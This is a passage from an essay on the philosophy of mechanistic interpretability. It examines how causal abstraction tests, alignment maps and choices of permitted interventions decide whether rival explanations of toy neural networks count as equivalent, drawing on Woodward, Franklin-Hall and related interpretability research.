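Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, make this dependence explicit. Since IIA checks only the answers, they drop the algorithm and declare what each swap should do. For example, a multiple-choice question asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its options X, C, P and A. The right answer is C, the second option. If we swap in the correct option's position from a question where the fourth option is correct, the model should answer A. Training then finds a small set of directions in the activations for which swaps have the declared effect. On a standard benchmark, the method performs about as well as training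 on answers computed by an algorithm. So a high score after such training is not evidence for one algorithm over another that gives the same answer for every swap.

The same paper uses a task in which swapping a city's continent should change the network's answers about the continent but not about the language. Suppose every swap we try changes both answers. We could conclude that the network has no separate variable for the continent, or we could say, like Sofia, that we have not yet intervened on the continent alone, and keep searching.

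But a trained map is not fully circular. Once training ends, the map fixes which change carries out each new swap, and the result can be wrong. Maps fitted to untrained Pythia models failed on new names, and no map made the algorithm that copies the first object fit much better than chance. A success is stronger evidence when the class of maps could have fit fewer results, which is why Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm for the task passes, just as every model that fits the data passes under the circular interpretation.

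### Interventions that change several variables at once

Sofia's complaint that Omar "also changed A" assumes that B can be changed alone, which isn't always possible. For example, nobody can change an object's total energy while holding each part of that energy fixed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) uses an example about energy to conclude that some high-level interventions are not meaningful, because some high-level variables are not logically independent.

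Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the same difficulty for wholes and their parts in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. On a popular account in the philosophy of neuroscience, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part changes the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour changes the part. For example, touching a mimosa makes its leaves fold and its cells release potassium, so the touch seems to be an intervention on the folding that changes the cells.

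Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the touch is not an intervention on the folding by Woodward's definition, which requires an intervention to reach its effect only through the chosen variable. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes, so anything that changes the folding also causes some change in the cells. If the folding doesn't cause what its parts do, the touch must affect the cells by a separate path. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it affects its target along more than one path. By this argument, every intervention on a whole is fat-handed.

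Woodward later amended the definition to exempt paths through the parts that make up the chosen variable. The touch then counts as an intervention, but the evidence it provides is weaker. The leaves and cells might change together because the cells are part of the folding mechanism, or merely because the touch affects both. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for further causes of the folding. If every cause we find also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the cells are part of the mechanism, though a later discovery could overturn this.

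For a neural network, the alignment map specifies which neurons make up a variable, so we don't have to infer them. But we still need something like Woodward's exemption. Under the 20-degree map, V1 is a combination of H1 and H2, so setting it means changing at least one of them, and the effect reaches the output through those neurons. The exemption does not determine how many variables we have changed. For example, setting H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28 on the input [0, 1] is a clean intervention on V1 under the 20-degree map but a joint intervention on V1 and V2 under the neuron-by-neuron map.

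In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, whether a high-level model passes depends on which intervention an action counts as. The system has one variable, a number from 1 to 4, with each value equally likely. The high-level model describes it by two independent binary digits, with 1 as 00, 2 as 01, 3 as 10 and 4 as 11. The only available actions set the number to a chosen value. Setting it to 1 makes both digits 0, whereas in the model, intervening on the second digit alone leaves the first one random. Under the rule that gives up D2, this mismatch refutes the model. Under a standard definition of causal abstraction, setting the number to 1 is a joint intervention on both digits, and the model passes.

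If we also permit an action that turns 2 into 1 and 4 into 3 but leaves 1 and 3 alone, we can set the second digit to 0 without changing the first, so the model passes that test too. Researchers can always build such an action in a neural network, because they can make a change depend on the current activations. They then have to decide whether to count it as a single intervention on one digit.

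## Whether any set of interventions is privileged

A researcher with full access to a neural network can set any combination of activations. Permitting all of these interventions is one way to avoid disputes about which to permit. The set would then no longer depend on anyone's judgement, and if two explanations were still equivalent, that would seem to be a fact about the network.

### Permitting every intervention

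An argument from four premises supports this hope.

1. *Each experiment has one result.* A trained network is deterministic, so a given input and a given change to the activations always lead to the same outcome. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, but the text so far determines the probabilities, and a researcher can record those.
2. *Researchers can run any experiment.* Geiger and colleagues ask readers to imagine unlimited experimental access to a brain, then point out that we already have such access to artificial networks, where only the cost of computing limits us.
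3. *Each candidate explanation comes with a fixed translation.* Its map specifies in advance which changes to the neurons it covers. Without this premise nothing could fail, because Jørgensen and colleagues argue that falsifying a causal model always depends on assumptions about which actions count as which interventions.
4. *Explanations contradict each other only through their predictions.* Woodward holds that there is no causal difference without a difference in what we could manipulate.

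If two candidates predict different outcomes for the same experiment, at least one is wrong, because the experiment has only one result. So if the permitted set contains every experiment, any two candidates that pass must agree wherever both make a prediction. They can still differ in vocabulary, like the version of the AND algorithm in V1 and V2 and the version in W1 and W2. They can also differ in coverage, if one makes predictions where the other makes none, or in detail, if one predicts the value of O and the other only its sign. Two incompatible explanations can both pass only if the set leaves out every experiment on which they disagree.

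In the copying network, for example, the candidate that reads x from h3 and the one that reads it from h1 + h2 do equally well on every natural state. Neither correctly predicts the result of every change to the hidden state. Only the full formula, 2·h2 + h3, does.

The argument is close to a tautology, since two candidates that match the network everywhere must match each other. It still implies that anyone who reports two incompatible but equally correct explanations must have left out an experiment. It doesn't help us find that experiment, and trying them all is impractical because removing every combination of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take more than 10^43 runs for a single prompt.

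### Explanations that fail only in unnatural states

One objection to using the full set of interventions is that it rules out good explanations because of states that never occur. In the example from Grant and colleagues, h1 and h2 cancel on every input, so "the average of h3 and h4 determines the answer" is correct until we change h2 alone. The complete formula, which includes h1 and h2, is correct under every intervention. So is a list of every weight in a language model, but researchers wanted to replace that list with something simpler.

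The simple explanation passes if we restrict its map to states in which h1 equals h2, because it then makes no prediction about the other states. The argument still holds, but we have only moved the restriction from the set of interventions into the explanation, and someone still has to decide which states an explanation should cover.

### Passing without saying much

Another objection is that a candidate explanation can pass the full set of interventions without telling us how the network works. For example, an algorithm with no intermediate variables passes because it makes no predictions about the hidden layer.

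Contrived maps cause a subtler problem. Under a non-linear map, the AND network implements an algorithm that checks whether its inputs are equal. Under the 20-degree rotation, it implements one that copies them. Both score 100 percent, so by the argument above they do not contradict each other. They are compatible because they make predictions about almost entirely different experiments. The 20-degree map labels only the four hidden states that inputs produce. The equality map also labels twelve others, such as (1.0, 1.0), so the predictions overlap only on the first four, where both algorithms are right.

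The equality algorithm would still pass if we required each candidate to label every hidden state. Suppose its variables are E, which is true when the inputs are equal, and a copy of x1. We keep the correct labels for the four natural states. For every other state, we label both variables true if O is above zero and both false if it is not. Although the network never compares its inputs, the algorithm then gives the right answer for every possible hidden state, because we computed O ourselves when we wrote the labels.

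Permitting every intervention therefore does not exclude contrived explanations; only restricting the maps can do that. Without such a restriction, two algorithms that most people would consider quite different can count as differing only in vocabulary.

### Productive activity

The fourth premise is also open to dispute. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as entities and activities that produce regular changes. On this view, an explanation should identify what produces these changes. The results of interventions are evidence for the explanation, but not its whole content. Two explanations could therefore predict the same result for every intervention but give different accounts of how the effect comes about.

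Two different circuits can output 1 if A or B is 1. One adds A and B and checks whether the sum exceeds 0.5. The other outputs 1 if A is 1, and otherwise copies B. When A and B are both 1, B contributes to the output in the first circuit but not in the second. Setting A and B cannot reveal this difference, because the circuits give the same output for all four combinations.

In a neural network, however, such a difference has to appear somewhere in the activations or weights. For example, a neuron might block B's signal when A is 1, and the full set includes interventions on that neuron. The full set could fail to detect a difference in production only if the difference lay outside the causal model, such as whether a multiplication runs on one chip or another. Few people would count that as a rival explanation of the network.

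The objection is stronger when we allow any map. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network built exactly like M*, the XNOR circuit in which D1 affects nothing, also implements M, in which the corresponding variable B1 is a cause of the output. Someone who thinks of mechanisms as productive can reply that the network does not implement M, because nothing passes from D1 to the output. We can reach the same conclusion without a theory of production if we require maps to use the network's own components.

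### Four candidates for a privileged set

If the full set is too demanding in some respects and too lenient in others, a smaller set might be the right one. Jørgensen's example, in which only X1 affects the output X5, through X3, can test proposals for such a set. One explanation attributes the output to X2 instead, but it passes all six original experiments because the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The table shows how that explanation fares under four proposals.

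| Permitted set | Does the explanation that credits X2 pass? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| States that real inputs produce | Yes, if (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only real inputs | Which inputs count as real |
| Settings of the architecture's components | No, if X1 and X2 are separate components | How we divide the network into components |
| All settings of the activations | No, unless its map excludes cases where X1 and X2 differ | Whether we accept missing predictions |
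| Whatever the purpose requires | Yes for predicting the output on the two inputs, no for deciding which input to disconnect | The purpose |

Permitting only natural states prevents interventions from activating hidden pathways, but in this example it also makes the test weaker than the original one. Setting X3 to 1 on the input (0, 0) produces an unnatural state, so that intervention is excluded and only two undisturbed runs remain. Even an explanation in which X4 carries the signal would then pass the test, although setting X4 changes nothing else.

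We also have to say which inputs are real. A language model accepts any string of text, so "real inputs" could mean the training data, the prompts users type or every possible string. If we count every input the network can accept, (1, 0) is real and the explanation fails.

The architecture's components have the advantage that engineers chose them before anyone proposed an explanation. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, attention heads and other obvious components often do not correspond cleanly to functional roles. On the AND network, permitting interventions only on single neurons excludes the 20-degree rotation.

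The architecture also does not determine how finely to divide the network into variables. Jørgensen allows readers to treat X1 and X2 as a single variable. That variable has only two values, so no intervention can change X1 or X2 alone, and the explanation that credits X2 passes.

Woodward discusses a similar case, in which a switch sends a train down the left or the right track and the train arrives either way. If a single variable describes the switch, the arrival does not depend on it. If each track has its own variable and the train takes the right track, we can hold the left track empty, and the arrival then depends on whether the train is on the right track.

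Permitting all settings of the activations gives the verdict Jørgensen wants, provided the explanation must make a prediction for (1, 0). But Franklin-Hall identifies a general problem with covering every possibility. In one example, a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet target. Woodward says that "red" explains the pecking better than "scarlet", because a good explanation pairs each value of the cause with a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall replies that a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" also meets this condition.

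We could exclude the scarlet–cyan variable by requiring an explanation to cover every way of bringing about the effect. The best explanation would then be that someone showed the pigeon a red target, fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. Franklin-Hall adds that narrowing the range of possibilities in a principled way is not at all easy.

Setting a neural network's final layer directly is analogous to stimulating the cerebellum, since a researcher can produce any answer this way. An explanation that covers every way of producing an answer has to include this intervention, even though it reveals nothing about how the network normally reaches the answer.

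Requiring an explanation to match every result can also favour a model that is more accurate but explains less. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows M except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A version of M that includes this error passes more tests than M does. But they suggest that M may still explain more, because it is simpler and allows us to say that the network has misrepresented the pair. If a larger system tends to correct the error, M also describes the behaviour that the corrections lead towards.

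The remaining proposal is to let the purpose of the explanation determine the set of permitted interventions. *How Computation Explains* (Richmond, 2022) defends a related view, that computational explanations in cognitive science work because they help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand this without a theory of what makes the brain a computer.

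Researchers risk defining their purpose by the tests they already have. Joshi and colleagues raise this problem for a proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to judge interpretability by its success on proxy tasks, which stand in for a more distant goal. Success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. In Jørgensen's example, the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the proxy. The explanation that credits X2 succeeds on them but fails when the two values in a pair differ.

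None of the four sets is right for every question. A failure on any set is permanent, but only a pass on the full set is final, because a candidate that passes a smaller set may still fail when someone adds an experiment. The full set is therefore the appropriate standard for a claim such as "X2 has no effect on X5 under any conditions". It is a poor standard for a claim about how the network normally works, where natural states matter more. We have to settle the purpose before choosing a set, because the purpose determines which kind of claim we are making.

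### The case for relativity

Joshi and colleagues give a strong argument that explanations are always relative to the available interactions. They describe two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up does not reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, a researcher may miss some structure in a network without the right kind of intervention.

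On this view, evidence identifies an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available interactions. Joshi and colleagues do not assume that one set of variables in the class is the true one. They compare different sets of variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. We can know only the structure that all members of the class share.

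How small the class needs to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two categories requires identifying the right variables only up to an affine transformation, which is an invertible linear function plus constants. Any such transformation preserves whether a flat boundary can separate the categories. Steering a model may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, because related concepts can share them. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each variable individually. Two explanations whose variables differ by a rotation could therefore be equally good for classification, while at most one is suitable for editing.

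Papers do not always make these limits clear. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each claim. They distinguished evidence about correlations, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in a particular case. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a patching experiment may show that some components are enough to change a behaviour, while the paper calls them "the circuit", as if there were no other.

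This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's undeveloped terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The survey gives researchers a good reason to state which interventions they permit, but it is not evidence for or against any set being privileged.

*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) defines the causes of a variable relative to a set of decisions. Roughly, the causes are a minimal group of variables such that changing the decisions cannot change the variable without also changing something in the group. Under this definition, a gene that stays the same whatever we decide cannot be a cause of anything.

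If the only decision in Jørgensen's example is whether to supply (0, 0) or (1, 1), X1 is a cause of X5 under this definition. So is X2, because X5 never changes unless X2 changes. The explanation that names X2 as a cause is therefore not mistaken relative to that decision.

McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that a causal model is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a space of possibilities. For example, the chain from X2 to X5 is accurate exactly when X1 and X2 match in every possibility in that space.

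### The case against relativity

The iron filings also illustrate the realist position, because one of them was magnetised before anyone had a magnet to test it with. The lack of a magnet limited only what an observer could find out. In a neural network, researchers can intervene on any weight or activation, so limited access is a weaker reason for relativism here than in most sciences. If explanations of a network are relative to something, it is mainly the choice of variables.

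Woodward holds that some choices of variables are better than others and argues that facts about the world often explain why. For example, the physics of gases explains why we can manipulate pressure but not many other quantities we could define. He also denies that causal claims depend on the interests of the person making them. An investigator may aim at causal explanation or only at prediction, but once the aim is specific enough, the system determines which variables serve it.

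Strevens objected that Woodward's original definition makes causation depend on how we choose to represent a system, because it defines a cause relative to a set of variables. Woodward replied that X is a cause of Y outright if it is a cause relative to at least one set of variables. Suppose X affects Y along two paths whose effects cancel exactly. If X and Y are the only variables, no change to X alters Y. If we add a variable on one of the paths and hold it fixed, changing X does alter Y, so X is a cause of Y outright.

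This reply resembles the proposal to permit every intervention, because one revealing experiment is enough to establish a cause, however unusual the conditions. It also has a similar weakness. Statham argues in *Woodward and variable relativity* (2018) that Strevens's objection fails, but that Woodward's account is too permissive without further restrictions. It could be too permissive about neural networks, for example, because many neurons can influence many answers if we set the other neurons suitably. In Grant and colleagues' example, h1 and h2 count as causes of the decision even though they cancel on every input. It is true that they are causes in this sense, but that does not help to explain any decision the network actually makes.

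*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recommends giving up Woodward's reply and accepting the relativity. Before asking a causal question, we have to decide which factors belong to the system, which outside processes count as interventions on it and what to treat as background. The paper argues that removing the relativity creates two notions of an unmediated cause, which sometimes apply to different pairs of variables but never lead to different conclusions about manipulating the variables under study. This conflicts with Woodward's principle that every causal difference is a difference in what we could manipulate.

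A realist can instead look for restrictions on variables. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses the rule that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. This rule excludes total cholesterol and the neuron-by-neuron map of the AND network, since each groups values that have different effects. But it does not exclude the map that makes the equality algorithm fit, because we chose that map's hidden states so that every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

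Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need more substantive restrictions on variables than they have offered. Geiger and colleagues mention that one could allow only "natural" variables, but point out that a purely interventionist account provides no basis for this. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers more modest guidelines, which usually do not single out one set of variables but give reasons to defend some choices and criticise others.

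The modest position fits the evidence from neural networks best. We have good reasons to reject the equality algorithm as an account of how the AND network works, since the comparison is computed in its map, but no similar reason to think that exactly one angle of rotation is correct if only the answers matter. Realists are right that some explanations are worse than others for reasons that do not depend on taste, but they have not shown that there is always a single best one.

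### Whether stating the set removes the arbitrariness

Once researchers have specified the permitted interventions, the admissible maps and the outcome to record, whether two candidate explanations agree is a matter of fact. Anyone who runs the same experiments will get the same result. In this sense, equivalence relative to a set of interventions is as objective as any other measurement.

This kind of objectivity is easy to achieve, however. If the set contains no interventions, it is an objective fact that every pair of explanations is equivalent. To learn something from an equivalence, we need a reason for choosing the set that does not depend on which explanation we hope will pass.

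The question we want to answer can provide that reason. In Jørgensen's example, asking which input matters means asking what happens when one input changes and the other does not. The set should therefore include (1, 0), and a tie without it shows only that the test was weak. If we only want to predict the output when the inputs match, (1, 0) is irrelevant, and the two explanations tie because they agree about everything we wanted to know.

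The same goes for the 15-degree and 20-degree maps of the AND network. They tie if we care only about the answer, but not if we also care how close O comes to zero.

Researchers should choose the set of permitted interventions before they see the results. Otherwise, they can dismiss any unwelcome result by saying the experiment used the wrong intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful sciences already restrict what counts as a given intervention through experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions, though often without saying so. Interpretability researchers have fewer shared conventions, so they need to state more of these restrictions.

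Sometimes the question is too vague to determine a set of interventions. "Which direction carries x in the copying network?" could mean "Which direction changes the output correctly when we swap it alone?", and then both h3 and the diagonal between h1 and h2 qualify. It could also mean "Which activation contributes to the output in an undisturbed run?", and then only h3 qualifies, because h2 is always 0 and h1 has no connection to the output. Both versions have definite answers, so researchers who disagree about the original question may first need to agree on which version they mean.
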